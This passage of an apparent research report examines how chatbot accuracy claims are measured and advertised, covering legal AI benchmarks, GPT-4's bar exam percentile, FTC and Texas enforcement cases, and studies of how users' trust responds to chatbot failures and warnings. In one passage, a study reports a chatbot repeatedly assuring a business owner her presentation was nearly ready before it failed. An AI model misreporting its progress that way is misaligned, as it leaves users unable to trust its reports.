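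These products have changed since 2024, but newer tests don't measure by how much. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) put 200 legal research questions to ChatGPT, three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers. An answer counted as accurate only if it had no incorrect elements. Alexi announced that it had scored 80% for accuracy, against 71% for the lawyers. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), all four products finished within four points of each other. With 200 questions, a gap that small could easily be due to chance, so the test gives little reason to pay extra for a specialist product. All four still struggled with some tasks, such as questions covering several jurisdictions, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*.

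Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in the results of the Vals legal AI research evaluation. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. It may have had good reasons, but if vendors can withdraw after taking part, the average published score will tend to be higher than the average for all the vendors tested.

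### The top 10% of which test-takers?

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said that the model had placed "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated bar exam, the test that US law graduates take before they can practise. Tech Brew (2024) explains that a separate paper had reported the score itself, 297 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which is enough to pass everywhere that uses the exam. The percentile turned out to depend heavily on whose scores GPT-4's was compared with.

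Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4's reported 90th-percentile rank comes from comparing it with people who took the Illinois exam in February. Many of them were retaking it after failing the previous July, and these repeat takers score much lower than test-takers in general. GPT-4's score of 297 falls to about the 69th percentile when compared with July test-takers. Martínez puts GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile among first-time takers overall, and at the 42nd on the essays. Its rank is lower still among only those who passed.

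A simple calculation shows how repeat test-takers can produce such a large change. Suppose that 62% of first-time test-takers score below 297, as Martínez estimates, and that 95% of repeat test-takers do, which is an invented figure. If a share $r$ of the people in the room are repeating the exam, GPT-4's percentile is

$$62 \times (1 - r) + 95 \times r$$

With 20% repeaters, it comes to about 69. With 85% repeaters, it comes to about 90. GPT-4's answers are identical in both cases.

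VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first worked out GPT-4's percentile reject Martínez's conclusion. Martínez, quoted in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, says the right comparison depends on the purpose. He would compare GPT-4 with first-time test-takers in general, or with people who passed if the percentile is supposed to show how it compares with an actual lawyer. That seems right, because most people who heard "top 10%" were probably thinking of lawyers, and hardly any would have pictured people who had recently failed the exam.

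OpenAI's statement was therefore close to true of one group of test-takers but misleading about the group readers had in mind. Adding "in February, when many people are retaking the exam" would have fixed it. GPT-4 is long out of date, but any claim that a chatbot beats a percentage of people still depends on which people it is compared with.

### Evidence before the advertisement

A researcher has to measure a product to show that its advertised accuracy is wrong, but a consumer regulator can ask the simpler question of what evidence the seller had when it made the claim. US law prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law, treats a factual claim about performance as deceptive if the seller lacked adequate evidence for it at the time. A company that advertises a guess of 95% accuracy can therefore break the law even if later tests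 confirm the figure.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's documents and advice were as good as a human lawyer's, and had not hired lawyers to check them. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and to stop saying that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence to support the claim. The FTC approved the final order in January 2025.

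DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The case produced no error rate for DoNotPay's documents. The FTC didn't need to determine how good they were, because its complaint was that the company hadn't done so.

Workado sold a program meant to detect chatbot-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) says that the claim covered all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* reports that Workado took the detector's model from Hugging Face, a public website where developers share models. The original developers had trained the model on academic text, and in their tests it detected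 only 53.2% of AI-written text of other kinds. Workado's customers mostly wrote marketing copy, and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested the detector on that kind of text, according to Truth in Advertising, a consumer group.

An FTC official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss", which may understate its accuracy. The 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the detector caught, and doesn't include how often it wrongly flagged text by people. If half the texts were by people and half by chatbots, the detector would be right 74% of the time if it wrongly flagged 5% of the human texts, and half the time, like a coin toss, if it wrongly flagged 53% of them. Both results are far below 98%, but the official made a smaller version of the company's mistake by applying a figure for one kind of text to the whole product.

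The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado paid nothing and did not formally admit wrongdoing. It had to email its customers a letter that the FTC had drafted, which includes the sentence "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims." It must also have good evidence whenever it makes a claim about its detectors' accuracy, and keep that evidence. Having evidence for each new claim matters because a detector that worked well on one year's chatbots may fail on the next year's.

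These orders don't specify how many answers a company has to grade, or who should grade them. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing, but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model. The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law. Because both companies settled, no court tested the allegations or ruled on how much evidence would have been enough.

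### Fewer than one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, which is the same number. At least four large Texas hospitals used the software. The Texas attorney general investigated and alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and that advertising them might have broken the state's law against deceptive trade practices.

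Texas and Pieces announced a settlement in September 2024. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces must either tell customers clearly what its measures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The agreement lasts five years, though the state can end it after one. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. No court ruled on the dispute, and the state alleged that the rate was "likely inaccurate" without giving a measured rate of its own.

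A severe hallucination rate below one in 100,000 would have been very hard to measure. When a test finds no errors, a rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the error rate at three divided by the number of cases. A tester would therefore have to check 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations before claiming such a rate. At two minutes per summary, that is 10,000 hours of work, or about five years for one person. Two minutes is optimistic, because the checker would have to compare each summary with the patient's record.

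Pieces produced enough summaries for such a test. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that it had generated more than 5.4 million. These would contain about 54 severe hallucinations at a rate of one per 100,000, and about 540 at one per 10,000. A doctor who saw one of them could not tell which rate was correct.

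The definition of "severe" matters as much as the number. If it covers only errors likely to kill a patient, the rate could be tiny even if many summaries got a date or a dose wrong. A hospital manager could easily take the claim to mean that nearly every summary was correct. Requiring the company to define the measure helps buyers see which errors the figure leaves out, though the definition wouldn't show whether the company had counted properly.

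### The cases of 2026

US regulators continued to bring cases over AI claims in 2026, but the main ones have not been about error rates. On 27 August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which will pay $930,000 between them. They had sold a service called "Active Listening", which they said used AI to target advertisements based on conversations picked up by people's smart devices. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) summarises the allegation that the service didn't listen to anyone and that the firms were reselling email lists at a large markup. If that is right, the claim was false whatever the test conditions or comparison group.

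Air AI, which sold conversational AI to small businesses, also settled in 2026. The FTC had accused it of making false claims about earnings and refunds as well as its services' performance. The proposed judgment is for $18 million, but the company's operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest.

On 1 July, the FTC also proposed a policy statement, mainly about companies that steer their chatbots' answers towards undisclosed ends, including ideological ones. It said that errors due to the limits of the technology don't necessarily break the law. But DiResta notes that, under the proposal, a company may still deceive people if it misrepresents how likely its system is to be wrong.

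Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that a company can't rely on disclosures hidden in its terms of service or fine print. Disclosures must be prominent enough to change what customers expect. By that standard, a condition such as "on academic text" would have to appear beside the 98% figure.

### What outsiders can check

The companies that build the leading models publish some of their own error rates in research papers and in the reports they issue with new models, often called system cards. These figures are usually more informative than an advertisement because they come with a named test and version. But a company can still choose which figure to put first. Suppose a model answers 97% of individual questions correctly, but answers every question correctly in only 86% of groups of similar questions. Its maker could truthfully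 advertise either number from the same test.

Outsiders can repeat a test only if the company releases the questions. Companies have good reason to keep some questions private, since developers could train models on published ones, but outsiders then have to trust the company's report of the full result.

Published tests also can't show what a company chose not to publish. If a company runs 20 tests and reports the best 10, each figure may be correct while the overall impression is too favourable. An outsider who reruns a published test will get about the same number and learn nothing about the unpublished ones. Outsiders can't see a random sample of customers' real questions either.

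How much outsiders can check depends on the product. Anyone who knew which model Workado's detector used could have downloaded it and tried it on a few hundred blog posts, but Workado's customers didn't know. Testing Lexis+ AI required a subscription and weeks of work by people trained in law, but the Stanford team didn't need the company's cooperation once it had access. An outsider would need confidential patient records to test Pieces, so in practice only the company and its hospitals could do it. A hospital that checked 300 of its own summaries and found no severe hallucinations could be fairly confident only that the rate was below about 1%, which is a thousand times the advertised rate.

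## Does learning of failures change how far users trust chatbots?

Few people will ever audit a chatbot, so most learn that chatbots make mistakes by noticing an error, looking for faults, reading the news or seeing the disclaimer under the chat box. Any of these might change their opinion of a chatbot, how they use its answers, or both.

Trust is a user's belief about how dependable a chatbot is, and reliance is how the user acts on its answers, such as by following them unchecked. A student may copy an answer from a chatbot they distrust because an essay is due, and a lawyer may check every citation from one they trust because a judge could punish a false one. A drop in trust therefore doesn't show that anyone has changed their behaviour.

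Lower trust isn't always an improvement. Users are well calibrated if they rely on a chatbot where it is dependable and nowhere else. Someone who gives up on a chatbot after one mistake avoids its other mistakes but also loses its good answers.

### Paying to use a tool that makes mistakes

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured reliance on an AI tool by how much people bid to use it. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams from written instructions, of which one, three or five failed. Some participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams and others on the most complex. Participants then looked at new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool draw them from their own instructions, earning 50 cents for each success.

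The researchers used a bidding method that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. The participant bids the highest price they would pay, and a computer draws a price at random. If the random price is no higher than the bid, the participant pays the random price and uses the tool. Otherwise, they pay nothing and can't use it.

This rule gives people a reason to bid what they think the chance is worth. Suppose someone believes that the tool has a 60% chance of success, which makes the chance worth 30 cents. If they bid 40 cents, they might have to pay 36 cents for it. If they bid 20 cents, they would miss out when the price was 25 cents. For someone who cares only about average winnings, the best bid in dollars is

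$$\text{bid} = 0.50 \times p$$

where $p$ is the chance of success as they see it. The last column below uses this formula to turn the average bids back into beliefs.

| Failures seen | Average bid | Chance of success implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 in 10 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 in 10 | $0.21 | 42% |

Participants who saw more errors relied on the tool less, but the change was modest. The tool's success rate fell from 90% to 50% across the three groups, while the belief in its success implied by participants' bids fell by only 12 percentage points. Some of this difference is reasonable. Participants had to write their own instructions, which might have been worse than the ones they had seen, and ten examples shouldn't override everything a person already believes about AI. People who dislike risk also bid less than the formula suggests. Even so, participants who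 had watched the tool fail half the time still bid nearly four-fifths as much as those who had watched it fail once.

The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a small gap that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected mistakes on easy diagrams to put people off more, because earlier experiments had found "algorithm aversion", in which people stop using a simple computer tool after seeing it make even a minor mistake, and punish it more than a human adviser who errs.

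Easy mistakes had no clear effect on bids, but they may have affected what participants believed. Before and after the experiment, participants answered questions about how useful they expected AI to be. Their expectations fell further after easy mistakes, but the difference was small and would not have been significant in a two-sided test.

### Judging a chatbot by its easy mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, found much clearer reactions to mistakes on easy tasks. They argue that people judge an AI system as they would a person. People who fail at easy tasks usually fail at harder ones too, so if an accountant can't add two numbers, her clients have good reason to doubt her tax advice. This inference can be badly wrong for AI, which may fail at an easy task but succeed at harder ones.

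One study tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 school maths problems and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person. The chatbot was no more likely to fail on problems that people found hard than on ones they found easy.

Other participants then predicted how an agent would do on one problem, saw how it had done on a different one, and revised their prediction. For 911 participants the agent was ChatGPT, and for 222 it was a randomly chosen person. Those predicting ChatGPT's results expected it to struggle with the problems that people found hard, but it didn't. They gave human difficulty about half as much weight as those predicting a person's results did. They also lowered their predictions more after ChatGPT failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and raised them more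 after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one.

This way of thinking can also lead people to use AI too much. In another experiment, participants chose whether to give each of 60 problems to a person or to an AI system, and found out each time whether their choice had succeeded. Half the problems came from an easy set and half from a hard set, with colours marking which was which. At the end, participants chose who should do ten more problems of each kind.

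| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Expected successes on the final 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 78% | 23% | 10.1 |
| AI does everything | 66% | 66% | 13.2 |
| People do the easy ones, AI the hard ones | 78% | 66% | 14.4 |

Someone who thinks of ability as a single scale will find it hard to accept the best choice in the table. They will reason that if AI beats people on the hard problems, it must be better at maths, and so should beat them on the easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that a person who reasons this way will settle on using AI for all the problems or none of them, even after seeing many results.

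To test whether a humanlike appearance encourages this mistake, the researchers gave the AI a name and made its answers appear as if someone were typing them. In this group, 34% of participants handed every problem to the AI. When the researchers described it as a "black box", only 15% did, and the share making the best choice rose from 55% to 73%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the 34% and 15% represent about 20 and 9 people. The experiment is good evidence that presentation affects how much people rely on the AI, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect precisely.

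The last experiment used Dewey, a real chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and child-rearing on the website ParentData.org. Most of its answers are very useful, but it sometimes answers a different question from the one asked. Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of useless answers to the same question, in which one answer was a more understandable mistake than the other. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or advice on brands of baby food. A person could plausibly make the first mistake.

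One group of 451 current or expectant parents saw understandable mistakes, and another group of 454 saw strange ones. Trust fell 75% further in the group that saw strange mistakes. At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or a link to parenting articles. Dewey was the choice of 49% of those who saw understandable mistakes and 39% of those who saw strange ones. After the experiment ended, only 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6 people) actually used Dewey.

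### Why did only one study find a strong effect?

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. One difference is how strange the easy mistakes were. For the ten examples, Anthis and colleagues used diagrams that ranged from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork or similar complication. A person could draw any of them, so failing on the simplest may not have seemed much sillier than failing on the most complex. In the other study, an easy mistake was recommending baby food to someone who asked about car seats, which is far odder.

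The participants also had different information. Anthis and colleagues showed people ten results and then a summary that included the error rate, while participants in the first maths experiment saw only one result. Someone who knows the overall error rate has less need to guess it from one silly mistake. But seeing more results doesn't always help, since a third of the people who used the humanlike AI still gave it everything after 60 problems.

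An average bid can also hide what people have learned. In the diagram experiment, participants bid on both easy and hard diagrams. Someone who had noticed that the tool failed on easy ones might bid less for those and more for the hard ones, so their average bid would hardly change even though they had learned where the tool was weak. The choice between Dewey and a set of articles did not let participants express such distinctions.

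Familiarity with AI may also affect how people respond to its failures. Participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five failures on easy tasks than after five on hard tasks, but those who did so more often showed no such difference. Anthis and colleagues found this pattern in a follow-up analysis, so another study would need to confirm it. If it holds, failures on easy tasks may damage trust less as more people learn that AI is good at some hard tasks and bad at some easy ones.

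### What users say after a bad answer

These experiments measured reactions within minutes. To study how mistakes affect trust in everyday use, researchers rely largely on self-reports. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some of the 49% may never have trusted chatbots much. Only 3% of participants expressed unrestricted trust, and many said that their trust depended on how important the question was, which is closer to good calibration than trusting chatbots equally on every question.

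People may also keep using a chatbot that they know makes mistakes. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), researchers spoke to a small-business owner in the United States whose chatbot repeatedly assured her that an investor presentation was nearly ready, then failed ten hours before the meeting. The researchers found that even serious errors like this did not significantly change how much people used AI if they felt it let them do more. One participant said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." However, a study of AI users probably includes few people who gave up after a bad experience, so it may overstate how forgiving users are.

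Some people follow a chatbot's advice even when they doubt it. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes a pilot test in which participants did computer-security tasks with a chatbot that gave bad advice. They quickly spotted its poor password suggestions, but some followed other advice despite doubting it. One accepted inaccurate advice about antivirus software, saying they were not an expert and liked getting a straight answer. Another said the chatbot had "shattered" their trust, and that they then stopped trusting it at all. A pilot test can't show how common either reaction is.

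Chatbots often apologise when users point out a mistake, and a good apology might restore trust whether or not the next answer is better. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people to choose between apologies in invented conversations. Participants generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake, but had no clear preference when the chatbot had made up a source. In every conversation, the chatbot then corrected itself, which real chatbots don't always do. Participants also only chose the apology they liked best, so the experiment doesn't show whether an apology makes anyone rely on the chatbot again.

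### Looking for faults can raise trust

In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to test a chatbot and flag any answers they considered problematic, questionable or unfair. The participants held 551 conversations and often failed to find the problems they expected. On average, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found a problem.

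Participants had only about two conversations each, and a short search that finds no faults is weak evidence that a chatbot has none. People also tended to look for obvious faults. The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, an account of the research, gives political favouritism and instructions for illegal acts as examples. Companies work hard to prevent such answers, so a chatbot that passes these tests may still have subtler biases that the user didn't think to check for.

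Trust also rose among people who did find problems, which is harder to explain. They may have expected worse. Someone who expects a chatbot to be wrong half the time and finds one bad answer among many good ones should trust it more. They may also have trusted the chatbot more because it was helpful. The Maryland account mentions its professional tone, quick replies and citations, none of which shows that an answer is right. Because the researchers compared ratings before and after the test, they can't easily separate the effect of looking for faults from the effect of using the chatbot for a while.

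People who trusted the chatbot more at the start were less likely to flag problems. They may have chosen easier questions or judged the answers more generously. In either case, inviting users to test a chatbot may be least useful to those who trust it too much.

### Reading about failures in the news

Most people who read about a chatbot's mistake did not see it happen, and many use a different chatbot. The closest evidence on how they might react comes from *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), which reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. The studies looked at failures of government algorithms, such as programs that calculate benefits. None involved a chatbot like ChatGPT, which came out after the research was complete.

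In one study, participants read a news article about an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, as in the real case, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely another algorithm was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky, and the second group rated how likely another person was to do so. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was also about half a point in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

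Longoni and colleagues explain the gap by people's belief that algorithms are much alike. Participants in another study rated algorithms as more similar to one another (5.60) than people who did the same job (4.46). Those who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge were just as likely to generalise. But the gap disappeared when the researchers told participants that the agents had little in common. In algorithm aversion, people turn against the tool that made the mistake, whereas here they become wary of a tool they have no information about.

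Every participant in these experiments read about a failure, so the half-point gap shows only that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. The researchers would also have needed ratings from people who hadn't read the article to measure how it affected trust.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to chatbots. People can't choose which program calculates their benefits and rarely see it work, so a news story may be their only evidence about it. Many chatbot users can also judge from hundreds of their own conversations, and they know ChatGPT and Claude as separate products. Still, generalising from one chatbot to another is often reasonable. In the EBU's news audit, all four assistants had similar rates of factual error, so a reader who heard about one assistant's errors had good reason to be careful with the others.

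People also seem to distrust AI somewhat when the news about it is good. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025), 1,491 US adults read about recent advances in linguistics, medicine and dating. Some read about AI and others about different scientific work. People trusted the AI advances less, with the smallest gap in medicine and the largest in dating. Because the experiment compares two kinds of good news, it can't show whether reading about AI's successes raises trust in AI or whether reading about its failures lowers that trust.

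When a chatbot garbles the news, people may also lose trust in the publisher it cites, even if the original story was right. Press Gazette reported on a BBC survey of 2,000 people in the UK, in which 36% of adults said AI providers should ensure accuracy and quality. But respondents didn't blame only the AI assistant, and the BBC concluded that distorted answers undermine trust in publishers too. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, which also surveyed 2,000 people in the UK, reports that 63% look to government and independent regulators to govern AI, yet people still hold media brands directly responsible. These findings are opinions about responsibility and don't show how many people stopped reading a newspaper because a chatbot misquoted it.

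### Rising use doesn't show that coverage has no effect

Chatbots have become very popular despite years of stories about their mistakes. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites an estimate that about 10% of the world's adults use ChatGPT at least once a week. That figure doesn't show whether people read the stories and carry on regardless.

The number of users can't show whether stories about a chatbot's failures put people off, because nobody knows how many users there would have been without the stories. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and would reach 300 million with no critical coverage. If the coverage puts off one in ten of those 300 million, the chatbot will still grow to 270 million users, nearly triple its current number, even though the coverage kept 30 million people away.

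The products also improved at the same time, companies built them into phones and office software, and people saw friends and colleagues using them. Popular chatbots also get more coverage, since a mistake by one with hundreds of millions of users is more newsworthy than the same mistake by a little-known one. Use and criticism can therefore rise together even if criticism discourages use.

The number of weekly users is a poor measure of how much people rely on a chatbot. Someone who used to copy ChatGPT's answers and now checks each one still counts as one weekly user, as does someone who has stopped asking about medicines but still asks for recipes. Critical coverage could have made both people much safer without lowering that number.

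A better test would randomly divide willing users into two groups, send one group reports of chatbot failures, and record for several weeks what both groups asked and which answers they checked. None of the studies described here did this. The evidence on news reports comes from short experiments and surveys, and is consistent with coverage having had a large effect on reliance or almost none.

### "Can make mistakes"

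Organisations often respond to criticism by adding a warning, as New York City did with its chatbot for businesses. A general warning is easy to add and never goes out of date, but it seems to have little effect on how far users trust a chatbot.

In October 2023, researchers in Germany showed 508 adults a conversation in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half the participants also saw a warning that the chatbot's sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality. The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. Those who saw it rated the chatbot slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful.

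More than half of the participants failed a later check on what they had learned about the chatbot's sources. But inattention doesn't fully explain the result, because the warning had no significant effect even among those who passed. The study was also large enough that it would probably have detected any effect that wasn't very small. Everything the chatbot told participants was correct, so if the warning had lowered trust, it would have made people doubt good information.

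*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with warning labels on a chatbot that took the user's side in a personal conflict. The researchers measured how much participants trusted the chatbot and how objective they thought it was, then asked whether they believed they were in the right and should apologise. The labels changed what participants thought of the chatbot, but not its influence on them. Measuring only their opinion of the chatbot would have overestimated the labels' effect.

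*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as an airline or a hospital. It separates three steps that other researchers often treat as one: suspecting that an answer is wrong, checking it, and deciding whether to act on it. A warning can fail at any step. The user may not notice it, may notice it but have no time to check the answer, or may check and still miss the mistake.

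Most of the reviewed studies measured whether people acted on the answer, but few measured suspicion directly, so it is often unclear why a warning fails. In one reviewed trial, the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed its advice on diagnoses. In another, warning people about AI as a source of information made them more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. Perhaps participants believed the warning but didn't connect it with the sensible-looking answer in front of them.

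Blanchard and colleagues found very few studies of real customers using an organisation's own chatbot. Warnings might work even less well with these customers, because the organisation is also telling them that its chatbot is useful. A bank's customers, for example, could reasonably assume that the bank has checked what its chatbot says about fees.

### Who checks the answers?

A warning to check important information will work only if people check the answers that are wrong. Yazan and colleagues tested this with 199 people, who each answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot. The chatbot gave three right answers and three wrong ones, arranged at random. A wrong answer might be that Venezuela has the most plant biodiversity in South America after Brazil, when the correct answer was Colombia. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, search the web or use another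 chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 opened none. Participants were no more likely to open one when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, which is unsurprising because the wrong answers looked much like the right ones. People who trusted chatbots more opened fewer outside sources.

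Yazan and colleagues found that trusting the chatbot more helped participants when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong. They compared participants whose trust differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average participant and a fairly trusting one. The more trusting participant had about 1.7 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was right, and about 0.7 times the odds when it was wrong. Across all the questions, these effects roughly cancelled out, so trust had no significant effect on accuracy.

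The researchers wrote questions meant to be difficult for chatbots and made their chatbot answer half of them wrong. Trusting users would do better with a more accurate chatbot, though they would still tend to accept its mistakes.

People who checked answers on more ordinary websites were not significantly more accurate, while people who consulted more AI tools were. The choice of questions may partly explain this. For each one, the researchers used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a quick search could easily appear to confirm it. Asking a second chatbot may still not be safer in general, because different models often make the same mistakes.

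Half of the participants used a friendly version of the chatbot that called each question "amazing" and added emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, their odds of agreeing with it were about twice those of the other participants. Across all answers, however, the friendly version had no significant effect on agreement, and its users were not significantly less accurate, so the evidence is weaker than the doubled odds suggest.

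*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that participants trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with accurate ones, so the presence of citations was not the only reason for their trust. Participants who looked at the citations tended to trust the answers less. Looking may have revealed problems, or people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to look.

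### Better calibrated, or only more cautious?

Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong. The table shows how many the user accepts without checking. The first row describes a trusting user, and the other two show how learning about failures might change that user's behaviour.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting user | 81 of 90 | 8 of 10 |
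| More cautious about everything | 63 of 90 | 6 of 10 |
| Better at telling which to doubt | 81 of 90 | 3 of 10 |

A user who becomes more cautious in general avoids two mistakes but checks or rejects another 18 right answers. That is worthwhile if the questions are about doses of medicine, but probably not if they are about films. The user in the last row avoids five mistakes without checking or rejecting any more right answers. If researchers measure only how often people accept wrong answers, both changes will look like improvements.

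Much of the evidence suggests that learning of failures changes how cautious users are in general. Participants in the diagram experiment appropriately lowered their bids when the tool made more errors, but an average bid doesn't show whether they knew which diagrams to distrust. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which 400 people received a chatbot's help with logic problems and numerical estimates. A disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words and a format that made people work out the answer each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not make people better at choosing when to rely on the chatbot. Some participants became more confident after relying on it when they shouldn't have.

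Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with 60 problems is more encouraging. A majority of participants worked out that they should use AI for the hard problems and people for the easy ones, even when the AI had a name and seemed to type. But the conditions were unusually good for learning, because the problems came in two clearly marked kinds and participants found out at once whether each choice had succeeded. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot about a pension may not discover a mistake in its answer for 20 years.

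Specific information seems to help more than general warnings. In another experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, people who read about where an AI system tended to fail became better at catching its errors and deciding when to rely on it, on three kinds of task. In a separate study, people relied less on wrong answers when a chatbot gave its sources. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explanation makes an answer seem complete without making it easier to check.

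Knowledge about chatbots may help in the same way. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who said they knew more about AI and chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly worse when it was right, as better-calibrated trust would produce. However, their advantage across all the questions was not quite significant, and they may have differed from the other participants in other ways.

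On this evidence, people who learn of failures often become somewhat more or less trusting, but they become better calibrated mainly when they also learn where the failures happen. This matters to anyone who writes about chatbots' mistakes, because a headline that chatbots are often wrong gives readers a reason to suspect every answer, while readers of a report that a chatbot gives out-of-date registration deadlines learn that they should look up the deadline.

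## Do failure reports change what organisations deploy?

After reports of failure, organisations have repaired chatbots, limited them, added warnings or switched them off, changing the service for every user. It is harder to tell whether the reports caused these changes, because organisations rarely explain their decisions and several things often change at once. New York City's chatbot for businesses is one of the best-documented cases, and the city took almost two years to remove it.

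### New York's MyCity chatbot

The city launched the chatbot in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, a project to bring its online services together. In its 16 October announcement, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), the NYC Mayor's Office promised business owners "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages, including advice on how to avoid fines.

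Five months later, reporters from The Markup and two local newsrooms, THE CITY and Documented, tested the chatbot with questions that a landlord or restaurant owner might ask. The Markup published their investigation, *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, on 29 March 2024. The chatbot had said that employers could take workers' tips, restaurants could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. New York forbids all three, with minor exceptions.

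The chatbot once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten staff members asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. If the answers were independent and the chatbot's error rate on this question was below about 74%, the chance of all ten being wrong would have been under 5%. The chatbot therefore probably got this question wrong often, but the reporters chose what to ask, so their results don't give an overall error rate.

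Mayor Eric Adams kept New York City's chatbot online. Offenhartz (2024) reports in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the mayor acknowledged it was "wrong in some areas" but said that only fearful people would run away from it. The city strengthened its disclaimer to tell users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*. It also told the Associated Press that a restaurant could serve cheese bitten by a rat.

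The city made repairs to the chatbot. At a council hearing in September 2024, transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024), chief technology officer Matthew Fraser said that it had moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and no longer answered questions outside its remit. Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez said that people had still been getting inaccurate answers the week before. In March 2025, a year after the investigation, the city expanded the chatbot to cover government services in general.

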